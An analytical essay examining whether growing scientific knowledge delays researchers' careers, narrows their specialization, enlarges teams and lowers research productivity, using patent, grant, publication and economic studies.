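Patents don't record birth dates, so he looked up inventors' names and zip codes on a website built from public records and found a unique match for about 56,000 people, or 7.5% of American inventors. The sample overrepresents independent inventors, because zip codes appear only on patents whose rights the inventor had not yet signed over to a company or university. This bias helps separate the effect of learning from that of waiting for a research job, since independent inventors don't need an employer to give them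 one. The trend remains when he adjusts for who owned the patent.

He then had to exclude most of these people because inventors' names are available only from 1975, so someone who first appears at 50 may have patented in the 1960s. He kept the 6,541 people who first appeared after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35. Their average age at first patent rose in 29 of 36 technological fields, but the rise was statistically significant in only 12. There was no upward trend among people whose first patent came after 35.

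The model also predicts that people in different fields get the same amount of education, and the age at first patent seems to fit this closely. The average is about 29 in 30 of the 36 fields, including 29.1 for furniture and house fixtures and 29.5 for organic compounds. Jones measures how much knowledge lies behind a patent by the size of its chain of earlier citations. When that chain is one standard deviation larger, first-time inventors are at most 0.1 years older.

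But he compared fields using only people aged 23 to 33. If first patents were spread evenly over those ages, the average would be 28 in every field. The range also excludes anyone who started at 40. Other age ranges give similar results, but they are narrow too. The near-equality across fields is therefore weaker support for the model than it appears. For the same reason, the rise over time could be larger than 0.66 years per decade.

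More recent data suggest the trend has reversed. Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman (2021), in *Invention and the Life Course*, used online directories to find the ages of about 1.5 million inventors granted American patents between 1976 and 2018. Among inventors with more than one patent, those who started in the most recent decade were younger than those who started in the previous decade. Kaltenberg and colleagues suggest that the patent office may have lowered its standards, or that larger teams may help young people get their names on patents.

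The second explanation is compatible with a growing burden of knowledge, because a narrow specialist can contribute one part of a team's invention well before she could have produced one alone. If so, the first patent no longer marks the end of training. It was always an imprecise marker. *The Age of Invention*, Brandeis University's account of the same research, reports that 22% of first-time filers were over 50, and they can hardly all have just finished training. The rise that Jones found is therefore evidence about the late 1980s and the 1990s, and it would be a mistake to extend it to the present.

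Mathematics is another field where people can start without a laboratory or much money. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, followed 48,851 researchers over 64 years and found a significant increase in the average age at which they first published in one of ten leading journals. Single-author articles also came to cite more references, as expected if mathematicians have more to read. But a mathematician's first article in a leading journal is often not their first article. If more people compete for the same pages, they will need more attempts to get in, so some of the increase in age will come from the wait to be accepted.

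The same problem is easier to see in economics. According to figures from the economist Daniel Hamermesh, reported by Inside Higher Ed, half of the authors in top journals were 35 or younger in 1963, and 62% in 1973, but only 33% in 2011. Hamermesh rejects longer doctorates as the explanation, so the change must have happened after people got their degrees. Part of it comes from more papers by older economists. The share of authors over 50 rose from 4% to 19% between 1963 and 2011, which would reduce the share of younger authors even if everybody started at the same age as before.

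### First grants

Waiting is most visible in American biomedical research, where a scientist usually becomes independent by winning an R01, the standard research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or an equivalent grant. According to Gingras and colleagues, the average age at which researchers with PhDs won their first NIH grant as principal investigators rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. That is an increase of more than two years per decade, about three times as fast as the rise in age at first patent and five times as fast as the rise in the age at which laureates earned their doctorates. It seems unlikely that the knowledge a biologist needs grew so much faster than the knowledge other innovators need.

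In *Changes in the National Cancer Institute's R01 workforce*, Antman, Gorelik and colleagues found that the average age of PhDs winning their first R01 grant from the institute, which is part of NIH, rose from 36.2 to 44.9 between 1990 and 2016. Their age at PhD increased only slightly, and nearly all of the delay came afterwards, as the median time from PhD to first R01 doubled from 6 to 12 years.

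About four of those six extra years came before scientists first applied, and the other two came between the first application and the award. The last two look mostly like waiting, since the applicants thought they were ready, though some probably learned from a rejection. The first four are harder to classify because they include postdoctoral training, the job search and setting up a laboratory, and Antman and colleagues had no separate data on each stage. A postdoctoral researcher may be learning a technique she needs, or doing experiments for somebody else until a position opens up.

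There are signs that growing competition made scientists wait longer. From 1994, universities could no longer make professors retire at a set age. The number of applicants to the institute more than doubled over the period, and the largest increases were among people over 50. In the four years that Antman and colleagues compared, young applicants were about as likely to win as older ones, so reviewers don't seem to have discriminated against them. This doesn't prove that most young scientists were ready, because those who weren't may never have applied.

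The size of the queue can also change for reasons unrelated to how much scientists have to learn. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a notice from an association of nurse leaders, reports that the funding rate for scientists within ten years of their degree fell from 26% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. The rate fell partly because more people applied, and partly because a new policy of paying for some multiyear grants in a single lump sum left less money for others.

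Even so, the age at first grant didn't rise that year. *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (NIH, 2026) reports that the number of first-time winners fell from 2,254 in 2024 to 1,735 in 2025, while their median age went from 43 to 42. The median includes only winners, so people still waiting for a first grant can raise it only if they win one later. Since 2009, NIH has given special consideration to "early-stage" investigators, who are within ten years of finishing their degree or clinical training and have not yet won a major grant. Their median age is 40 (NIH, 2026).

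The age of new grant-holders has levelled off. Gingras and colleagues cite some forecasts that it would reach 48 or even 54 by 2016, but the median in the NIH figures has stayed at about 42 since 2021, or 41 for those with PhDs. The average for PhDs was 42.1 in 2025, hardly higher than in 2004, although the set of grants counted may have changed somewhat.

Knowledge kept accumulating during those two decades, so if learning had caused all of the earlier increase, the age should have kept rising. The queue may have stopped getting longer. The policy of favouring early-stage investigators may have helped, but at the cancer institute the time from PhD to first grant began to level off around 2005, four years before the policy started. Scientists may also have responded to further growth in knowledge by specializing more instead of training longer. Jones's model doesn't predict this, because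 in it people spend longer in education as incomes grow, but it could happen if training required nothing but time.

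## Narrower specialists and larger teams

"Specialization" can describe a person, a paper or patent, or a team, so tests of whether researchers have specialized more need to distinguish between these meanings. A person is narrow if she masters a small part of the frontier, a paper or patent is narrow if its topics are closely related, and a team is narrow if its members all know much the same things. In D = E/b, b is only the breadth of a person.

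The breadth of researchers' knowledge and the breadth of their papers can change separately. Suppose a chemist who knows statistics used to run drug studies alone, and a chemist and a statistician now run them together. Each is narrower than she was, but their papers cover the same topics and the team knows as much as she did. If they then split one long paper into three, each on a single side effect, the papers become narrower although neither researcher knows any less. So we can't tell how broad researchers' knowledge is just from the topics of their papers or the size of their teams.

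### More inventors per patent

Jones found that the average number of inventors on a US patent rose from 1.70 in 1975 to 2.25 in 1999. It rose in all 36 technological fields and for every type of owner, so a shift towards a few fields with large teams can't explain the increase.

Teams writing academic papers also grew over the second half of the 20th century, in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering, all 54 social sciences, and 24 of 27 fields in the arts and humanities. These figures come from a count by Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi, cited in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013).

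Growth in team size is weak evidence on its own for the burden of knowledge, because it has many possible causes. Agrawal and colleagues list cheaper communication and travel, expensive shared equipment, and changing norms about who counts as an author. A colleague who would once have been thanked in the acknowledgements may now be a co-author. Academics under pressure to publish may also spread their risk over several joint projects. Equipment can't explain much of the growth in mathematics, where the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%, but the other causes could.

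Jones also compared fields and found that drug patents had 2.90 inventors on average, while patents for amusement devices had 1.41. Teams were larger where the chain of earlier patents was longer, both across fields and within them. Among patents with the longest chains, an increase of one standard deviation in chain length went with about one more inventor. Large teams cite fewer patents directly, so their longer chains aren't the result of citing more. But the citation data go back only to 1975, so the chain partly measures how busy a field has been recently. A busy field may have large teams because it attracts money for staff, even if newcomers have little more to learn.

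### Inventors who stay in one field

Jones measured an inventor's breadth by the probability that her next patent falls in a different technological class from her last one, using the patent office's 414 classes. Among people who invented alone, this probability was roughly half and fell by about 3 percentage points, or 6%, per decade between 1975 and 1993. It fell in 34 of the 36 fields, although the decline was statistically significant in only 20.

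He left out teams because the patent office classifies patents, not inventors. A battery chemist who works first with phone engineers and then with car engineers may have patents in two classes, even though she only did battery chemistry. Inventors who become narrower and join larger teams may therefore switch classes as often as before. A solo inventor has to supply all the knowledge herself, so she should switch less if she becomes narrower. Collaboration also seems to draw scientists into new subjects. In *Collaboration and topic switches in science*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2024) found that the more collaborators a scholar has had, the more likely she is to start on a new topic.

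Jones also had to allow for the data ending in 1999. Inventors who switch fields tend to take longer to patent again, so the data would miss more of the switches by people who patented in the late 1990s, making later inventors look more specialized than they were. He therefore compared only patents with applications at most three years apart, which limits the result to inventors who patent fairly often.

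Solo inventors are a shrinking group, though, and perhaps an increasingly unusual one. Suppose an inventor has an idea outside her field, and she brings in a partner because phone calls are cheap, instead of studying the subject herself. Her patent drops out of the sample of solo patents, so solo inventors appear to switch fields less often, even though she knows as much as she did before.

We can combine the 6% decline with the rise in the age at first patent of 0.66 years per decade. If training starts at 18 and ends with a first patent at about 29, it takes 11 years, so the rise lengthened it by 6% per decade. If breadth also fell by 6% per decade, the distance to the frontier would have grown by about 13% per decade. This figure is very rough, because the two trends cover different years and the chance of switching fields needn't be proportional to breadth. But it is far below the growth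 in the number of journal articles, about 70% per decade, as we would expect if newcomers can ignore most of them.

### Soviet mathematics after 1990

These trends can't show that new knowledge caused teams to grow, since email, funding and much else changed over the same decades. Agrawal and colleagues therefore studied the collapse of the Soviet Union, which moved the frontier of knowledge suddenly, and further in some fields than in others.

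Soviet mathematicians led the world in some subfields, but their government restricted foreign travel and publication, and few outsiders read Russian. The restrictions ended around 1990. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then learned from a Soviet colleague that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

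Mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had many more results to learn, but mainly in the subfields where the Soviets were strong. From 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics ranked by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s, Agrawal and colleagues compared the top three (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the bottom three (geometry, manifolds, and commutative rings and algebras). The data cover about 133,000 papers from 1970 to 2010. They dropped every paper with a Soviet author, since teams could otherwise have grown just because Soviet mathematicians were now free to join them.

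| Authors per paper | Before 1990 | After 1990 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-rich subfields | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviet-poor subfields | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew in both groups, but by about 8% more in the Soviet-rich one (1.33 / 1.23 = 1.08). The gap between the groups had been stable for two decades before 1990, then widened gradually and became statistically significant after about eight years. A slow response makes sense if people adapt mostly through what they choose to learn as students, but it also leaves more time for other causes to affect team size.

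Individual mathematicians also became more specialized. Agrawal and colleagues counted the detailed subject codes under which each mathematician had published in the previous five years. After 1990 this number fell by 7% more in the Soviet-rich subfields. When they followed the same people over time, the difference was only 1%, so most of the decline came from changes in who was publishing. Among mathematicians five years into their careers, the difference was 6%. We would expect this if established researchers kept the breadth they already had and newcomers had more to learn.

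But Soviet mathematicians added to competition as well as to knowledge. Borjas and Doran, who devised the ranking of subfields, found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet research became less productive after many Soviet mathematicians arrived. Some moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing. Mathematicians who fear for their jobs might join more projects to spread the risk, which would also make teams larger.

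To separate the two effects, Agrawal and colleagues looked at Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians settled. In Japanese journals, teams also grew by about 7% more in the Soviet-rich subfields. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), the published version of the study, adds that the effect was not correlated with the local population of Soviet scholars. Because the job market for mathematicians is partly international, competition may still have played a role, but it probably can't account for the whole effect.

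The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The main comparison involves only six subfields, so one subfield where teams grew for unrelated reasons could strongly affect the result. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the top three subfields with all the others, the extra growth was about 5%. When they used the full ranking, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

They roughly calculate that new knowledge accounts for 24% of the growth of teams in the Soviet-rich subfields, because 8% is about a quarter of 33%. The true share could be higher, since knowledge was also growing in the Soviet-poor subfields. It could be lower in sciences that depend on large equipment. Researchers may also find it easier to absorb new results that arrive gradually than decades' worth at once.

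### Fewer generalists

In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) examined 49 million publications by 3 million scientists between 1900 and 2020. They measured how quickly the number of fields a scientist has published in rises with the number of papers. A simple count of fields would make prolific scientists look broad, since every paper is another chance to enter a new field. They found that the number of fields grows roughly in proportion to N^h, where N is the number of papers and the exponent h differs from person to person.

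Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has an h of 0.72. Every time his number of papers doubled, his number of fields grew by about 65%. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has an h of 0.23, so his number of fields grew by only 17% each time his number of papers doubled.

Lin and colleagues classify scientists in the top quarter by h as generalists. The share of generalists among new scientists declined over the 20th century in all ten disciplines, most sharply in the natural sciences.

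In an earlier study, *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, the same four researchers (Risha, Lin and colleagues, 2023) counted scientists as generalists if no single field made up half or more of their first-author papers. The share of generalists fell from about 55% in the 1960s to 40% in the 2010s. This measure may overstate the decline, because scientists who started recently have had less time to publish, and those with only three papers, the minimum for inclusion, count as generalists only if all three are in different fields.

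How much the decline matters depends on how much breadth helps. Lin and colleagues measured how disruptive papers were by 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. A paper is more disruptive the more later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Both generalists and specialists wrote less disruptive papers as they aged, but generalists' late-career papers were about as likely to be among the most disruptive 5% as specialists' early-career papers.

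Generalists' work was more innovative on these measures, but they published substantially fewer papers a year, so we can't tell whether breadth is a net benefit. We also can't tell whether entering new fields keeps people innovative or whether people who were already unusually original are more likely to enter them. Risha and colleagues found that 82% of scientists with at least ten papers stayed generalists or stayed specialists, which suggests that breadth is partly a matter of temperament.

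The results for teams are a reason to distinguish a paper's breadth from that of its individual authors. Lin and colleagues found that papers citing more fields were less likely to be disruptive, but that at any given number of fields, teams of generalists did better than teams of specialists. Risha and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern. As the number of fields rose from three to ten, specialist teams' chance of producing highly disruptive work fell from 5.5% to 4.3%, while generalist teams' chance held steady. If the generalists' breadth itself causes the difference, specialists who together cover a wide range are not a full substitute for people who each cover much of it.

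### Larger teams, narrower papers

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) measured papers, people and teams side by side in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* They drew 500 articles a year from each of six broad fields for 2010 to 2025, leaving 47,959 after exclusions. For some of the articles, they picked one author at random and reconstructed that author's earlier publications, yielding usable histories for 1,316 people.

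Breadth here means the average distance between topics. The distance is 1/3 for two topics in the same subfield, 2/3 for two in different subfields of the same field, and 1 for two in different fields.

| Measure | Period | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 2010 to 2022 | +37.3% | 34.4% to 40.3% |
| Breadth of a paper's topics | 2010 to 2022 | −0.014 | −0.020 to −0.009 |
| Breadth of the works it cites | 2010 to 2022 | +0.027 | 0.000 to 0.055 |
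| Breadth of a person's earlier papers | 2010–2014 to 2019–2022 | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

Teams became much larger and papers slightly narrower, but established authors were about as broad as before. A typical author's breadth was about 0.7 at the start. If it had fallen by 6% per decade, as field switching did among solo inventors, it would have dropped by about 0.036, which is well outside the interval.

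This makes it hard to attribute the recent growth of teams to narrower expertise. In Jones's model, team size depends roughly on the breadth of the idea divided by the breadth of each member's knowledge. If papers are slightly narrower and teams are 37% larger, each person's breadth should have fallen by more than a quarter. Nee and colleagues found no decline close to that size. Much of the growth since 2010 probably has other causes, such as projects that need more people or more generous authorship rules.

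Their measure could hide some narrowing, however, because it includes all of an author's earlier papers, even those to which she contributed only one specialized part. As teams grow, people's names appear on more varied work. Jones avoided this problem by studying solo inventors, and Risha and colleagues reduced it by counting only first-authored papers. The sample of 1,316 people also covers a short period, in which a gradual decline could easily go undetected. The decline that Risha and colleagues found, 15 percentage points in half a century, is only 3 points per decade.

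The trend did not clearly change after 2022, when AI chatbots came into wide use. Papers were narrower than earlier trends predicted in four of the six fields and broader in the other two. Subfields with a lot of AI research did not change noticeably more than the rest. The average author's earlier work was somewhat broader in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014, by 0.033. But the difference was about half as large when Nee and colleagues looked at each author's last ten papers instead of the last five years, so some of it may come from people publishing more.

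### Scientists who switch topics more often

A study of physicists seems to contradict Jones's result on field switching. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) looked at 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each in American Physical Society journals. They linked two of a physicist's papers if they shared a reference, and treated each sizeable cluster of linked papers as a topic. The number of topics per physicist hardly changed over the decades, but physicists became more likely to switch topics from one paper to the next.

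Researchers can switch topics more often without working on more of them. A physicist who writes four papers on magnets and then four on lasers switches once. If she alternates between the two, she switches seven times but still has two topics. Zeng and colleagues found a similar difference between earlier physicists, who tended to stay with a topic for a long time before moving on, and recent ones, who work on several almost at once. The same ambiguity weakens Jones's evidence, since solo inventors may have switched less only because they stayed longer with each line of work, while covering as many fields over a lifetime as before.

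A constant number of topics doesn't prove that breadth stayed constant. The method divides each physicist's own papers into clusters, so the count could have stayed the same even if every topic had become narrower. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) similarly criticizes counts of switches for treating moves to neighbouring and distant topics as equal.

*Quantifying the diaspora of knowledge in the last century* (De Domenico, Omodei and Arenas, 2016) maps authors' moves between all areas of research, using more than 35 million papers. Around 1910, authors seldom published much outside their own area. By 2010, they were moving between almost all areas. But the map links two topics if even one author moved between them, and there were far more authors by 2010, so it would have gained links even if each author's chance of moving had stayed the same. Authors who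 change areas may also let their old expertise lapse, so a varied career doesn't mean that someone was broad at any one time.

### Rewards for narrow work

Researchers may also specialize because it helps their careers. Nee and colleagues found that papers scored about 8% higher on a measure of citations when their authors had one standard deviation more previous work in the paper's subfield. Authors with broader backgrounds had no clear advantage. Zeng and colleagues found that the physicists with the most citations per paper switched topics less than average at every career stage, and the most productive ones switched less during their first dozen years. They conclude that funders should encourage young scientists to concentrate on their current topics. Lin and colleagues would prefer more support for people who move between fields, but they agree that training, hiring, promotion and funding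 largely reward specialization.

Such rewards can explain why researchers have become *narrower*, though, only if they have grown stronger, and none of these comparisons shows whether they have. The rewards may also result from the burden of knowledge. If a subfield takes many years to learn, people who have spent those years on it will do better work there, and others will cite them more.

Specialization could also spread through supervision. Lin and colleagues matched 87,840 scientists with their supervisors and found that generalists tend to train generalists and specialists tend to train specialists. If specialists publish more, and so get more of the jobs that involve supervising students, each generation could be more specialized than the last even if no one were responding to the amount there is to learn.

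This explanation fits the patents and the Soviet case less well. Independent inventors don't need tenure, and the decline in field switching remained when Jones adjusted for who owned the patent. Universities had no obvious reason, except perhaps competition for jobs, to start favouring narrow work just after 1990 in partial differential equations but not in commutative algebra. If inventors had specialized only for the rewards, they should have been able to start sooner, but their starting age rose in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

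## Are ideas getting harder to find?

If the burden of knowledge is slowing progress, the average researcher should now add less to it than researchers used to. The best-known attempt to measure this comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (This is Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, not Benjamin Jones.) They define

research productivity = growth rate of output / effective number of researchers.

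Output can be anything that research improves, such as the density of computer chips or crop yields, and its growth is measured in percent per year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers. If an industry's research budget triples while those earnings double, it has 1.5 times as many effective researchers as before.

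"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses as its main example Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by roughly 35% a year. That rate held for nearly half a century, but sustaining it in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips, measured as growth per researcher, therefore fell by about 6.8% a year.

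### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

The rates below come from the working paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). The two figures for each crop come from two versions of the calculation.

| Output | Period | Research productivity, change per year | Years to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7 or 11 |
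| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 9 or 16 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 11 or 21 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 21, or no fall |
| New types of drug | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |

For diseases, Bloom and colleagues compare the years of life saved with the number of clinical trials. For cancer, this ratio fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people per trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 years to less than one. But both ratios had risen substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. The measure is also imperfect, because it would fall if regulators or doctors demanded more trials of each treatment, even if treatments were no harder to discover.

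For the whole economy, research output is measured as growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital can't account for. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold while this growth slowed by less than half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. On a log scale, the increase in research effort accounts for about 84% of that fall (ln 23 / ln 41) and slower growth for the other 16%. The main question is therefore why so much more research didn't speed up growth.

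Some of the additional research may have duplicated other work. When Bloom and colleagues assume that doubling the number of researchers raises useful effort by only 68%, research productivity for the whole economy falls by 4.1% a year instead of 5.3%. Duplication on that scale would explain a bit less than a quarter of the decline.

A more fundamental objection is that progress within any one technology may always slow down, while growth continues because people invent new technologies, such as electricity after steam power, and later semiconductors and gene editing. But if this kept research productivity constant overall, it would be constant in the figures for the whole economy, and it isn't. The opposite objection is that the totals are misleading because the extra researchers spread out over a growing number of products, leaving each product with as many researchers as before. The studies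 of chips and crops avoid this problem because they measure individual products. It is still possible that all of the extra researchers went into improving existing products, while a constant number of others kept inventing new ones at the old rate. Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely, since no growth model they know of would produce it in a growing population.

Economics seems to renew its subjects in this way. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, sorted more than 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of the literature rose, peaked and declined, while new topics kept the total growing. But the total doesn't measure productivity per person. The number of papers grew by 3.2% a year and the number of authors by 4.7%, so papers per author fell by nearly two-thirds over 70 years. Aghion and colleagues attribute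 this to economists publishing more of their work in journals outside the sample, and find that the average author's total output rose.

Bloom and colleagues also studied companies listed on the stock market, to check whether chips and crops were unusual. Among 469 firms followed across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average and research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell 9.2-fold. Productivity rose in only 12% of the firms. These figures exclude decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but productivity still fell almost eightfold when those decades were included and counted as 1% growth. The company data are the weakest part of their evidence, because sales growth depends on much besides ideas. A young company that has just found its market will usually grow faster than it does 20 years later, however good its research is.

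The economist Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation on his website New Things Under the Sun, likewise concludes that innovation mostly gets harder.

### Is steady percentage growth a fair standard?

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a blog post about the paper, asks why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark for constant difficulty. Doubling the 2,300 transistors of the Intel 4004 adds only 2,300 more, but after 21 doublings, the next one adds nearly 5 billion. Between 1971 and 2014, doubling every two years made chips about 3 million times as dense, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. If productivity is measured by the number of transistors each researcher adds per chip every year, chip research became about 165,000 times as productive.

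Bloom and colleagues concede much of this. They define an idea as whatever raises output by a fixed percentage, call this definition convenient, and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. They chose the definition because many growth models assume that a constant number of researchers can keep output growing at a constant percentage rate. If that were true, a government could raise the growth rate forever by permanently subsidizing research. Their evidence counts heavily against this assumption, however we define an idea.

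The choice of standard matters less outside chips, because it can reverse the result only where output has grown as much as it has in chips. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the crop yields in the study grew by about 1.5% a year over four decades, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold. That growth made yields 1.8 times as large, so even the absolute gain per researcher fell to between a third and a thirteenth of what it was. For the whole economy, productivity roughly tripled while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, so the absolute gain per researcher fell about 14-fold.

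Chips are also a less extreme case than their 6.8% annual decline in research productivity suggests. Their research productivity fell by only about 0.2% for each 1% increase in chip density, while in the whole economy it fell by more than 3% for each 1% increase in productivity. The annual decline was fast in chips because the industry expanded its research so quickly. Bloom and colleagues think that expansion was worthwhile because so many other industries use better chips.

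### Patents per dollar of research

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth will look like a shortage of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead. They linked American patents to Census Bureau records of private firms from 1977 to 2021, then examined separately how research leads to patents and how patents relate to growth.

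Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half between the late 1970s and the 2010s. Among companies listed on the stock market, the ratio fell over the period, so the result depends heavily on which firms are counted. The patents don't seem to have become more trivial, since citations per dollar also rose. So did "breakthrough" patents per dollar, which are patents whose text differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones, although breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom of the late 1980s and 1990s and then dropped sharply.

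Fort and colleagues also estimated how a given firm's patenting changes as it does more research. Doubling a firm's accumulated research predicted about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s. They found a clear decline in patenting that affected all firms, regardless of their research, in only two of 18 versions of the analysis.

These results and those of Bloom and colleagues can both be correct, although they seem to contradict each other. Suppose a field has 100 inventions and ten researchers, who each make one new invention a year, so the number of inventions grows by 10%. Once the field has 1,000 inventions, growth of 10% requires 100 new ones, and so 100 researchers. Each researcher is as inventive as before, but research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it has fallen by 90%. Whether ideas have become harder to find depends on whether a new invention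 adds a fixed amount or a fixed percentage to what people can do.

Fort and colleagues tested whether patents had lost value by comparing growth in firms' patent stocks with growth in their sales per worker. In 1977–1982, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose patent stocks grew 10 points faster. In 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points, so the link between patents and growth did not weaken. The decline in growth came in the part that patents don't predict. After 2007, these other factors reduced patenting firms' sales, allowing for changes in employment.

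But the comparison uses the percentage growth in a firm's patents. A firm with 1,000 patents needs ten times as many new ones as a firm with 100 to get the same predicted growth. The link can therefore stay strong even if each new patent contributes less than the last. Fort and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that the growth rate of the country's total patent stock rose over the period, with large swings, instead of falling as the stock expanded.

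A larger gap is that the analysis doesn't separately measure how much firms benefit from one another's ideas. Most theories of growth give these spillovers a central role, and Fort and colleagues suggest that they may have declined. Their analysis would include such a decline among the "other factors", although it would mean that ideas had become less useful to the economy as a whole. One possible cause is that firms have become better at keeping rivals from using their inventions. Another is that narrower specialists produce ideas that fewer people outside their specialty can use, in which case the decline that patents don't explain would include part of the burden of knowledge. Nobody has shown that this happened, but patent counts can't rule it out.

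Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because firms keep some inventions secret and patent others mainly to obstruct competitors. A 50% rise in patents per dollar therefore doesn't imply a 50% rise in inventiveness, but the absence of any general fall is still evidence against the simplest version of fishing out.

### Rivals and markets

Firms may also be earning more from research than they used to. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) studied American manufacturers between 1976 and 2018 and found that the effect of an additional dollar of research on a firm's output rose sharply. Economic growth did not rise as well, they argue, because rivals' research also improved and made each firm's innovations obsolete sooner.

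Suppose a firm creates ideas worth $10 million every year. If its existing ideas lose 10% of their value annually, its stock of ideas levels off at $100 million, because the yearly loss then equals the yearly gain. If they lose 20%, the stock levels off at $50 million, even though the firm is just as creative. Ando and colleagues conclude that faster obsolescence reduces how much research contributes to productivity growth.

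However, returns to a firm can differ from returns to society. A company that designs a slightly better phone can earn a fortune by taking customers from the previous leader. High returns therefore show that firms can still find profitable ideas, but not that a constant number of researchers could keep the economy growing at a constant rate.

The essay in Asterisk blames markets more generally. For example, plant breeders might develop a series of excellent seeds that farmers don't buy because they haven't heard of them or think they're risky. Yields would then stagnate even though research was going well. The essay cites evidence that less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones, and that firms behind their industry's leaders have become less likely to catch up.

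This could well explain part of the recent slowdown. It is less convincing as an explanation of the whole pattern, because slower growth accounts for only a small part of the fall in research productivity since the 1930s. Markets would have had to worsen enough to cancel the benefit of a 23-fold increase in research. The explanation also doesn't fit chips well. Density is a property of the chip itself, and the industry needed 18 times the research to keep improving it at the same rate, even though demand for better chips was growing fast.

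### Disruptive papers

A related dispute concerns disruptiveness, the citation measure on which generalists did better than specialists. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in 2023 that the average disruptiveness of papers and patents had fallen steeply over several decades. Critics replied that databases lack the reference lists of many older papers. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible score once it is cited, because the database can't show later papers citing its sources, so these gaps make the past look more disruptive than it was. Park and his co-authors answered that the decline remains after they allow for such papers. Longer reference lists also lower scores, because they make a later paper more likely to share a source with the paper it cites. Even if the decline is real, it is poor evidence about research productivity, because disruptiveness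 measures how a paper relates to earlier work and not how much it adds.

### How much of the decline does the burden explain?

Jones estimates that starting their careers later reduced innovators' lifetime output by about 30% over the 20th century. Output per researcher fell by about 70% over the same period. He concludes that the later start can explain nearly half of this fall, presumably by dividing 30 by 70, which gives 43%.

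This calculation overstates the later start's share of the fall. It in effect applies the later start first, reducing output from 100 to 70, and then everything else, reducing it from 70 to 30. We could just as well apply the other causes first. They would reduce output from 100 to 43, and the later start would then reduce it by 30%, from 43 to 30. That is 13 of the 70 points, or only 18% of the fall.

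The answer shouldn't depend on the order. The causes multiply (0.70 × 0.43 = 0.30), and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the share of the later start in proportional terms is

ln 0.7 / ln 0.3 = 0.357 / 1.204 = 0.30.

The later start therefore explains about 30% of the fall, and other causes explain about 70%.

Even this figure is uncertain because it depends on the length of the delay, which Jones estimated at 8.3 years, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 14. If a delay of 8.3 years reduces lifetime output by 30%, a full career equals about 28 years at peak productivity. A 3-year delay would then explain roughly 10% of the fall, and a 14-year delay nearly 60%. Some of the delay may also have been spent waiting instead of learning. If we count only the four-year rise in laureates' age at their highest degree, the delay explains about 13% of the fall.

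These two numbers are also not directly comparable, because one measures lifetime output per person and the other measures annual output per researcher. If people spend eight more years as students, and the statistics count only those with research jobs, there are fewer researchers, but each may produce as much per year as before. The delay lowers output per researcher only to the extent that people are counted as researchers while still learning, as many postdoctoral scientists and junior engineers are. So 30% probably overstates how much the later start alone lowers output per researcher.

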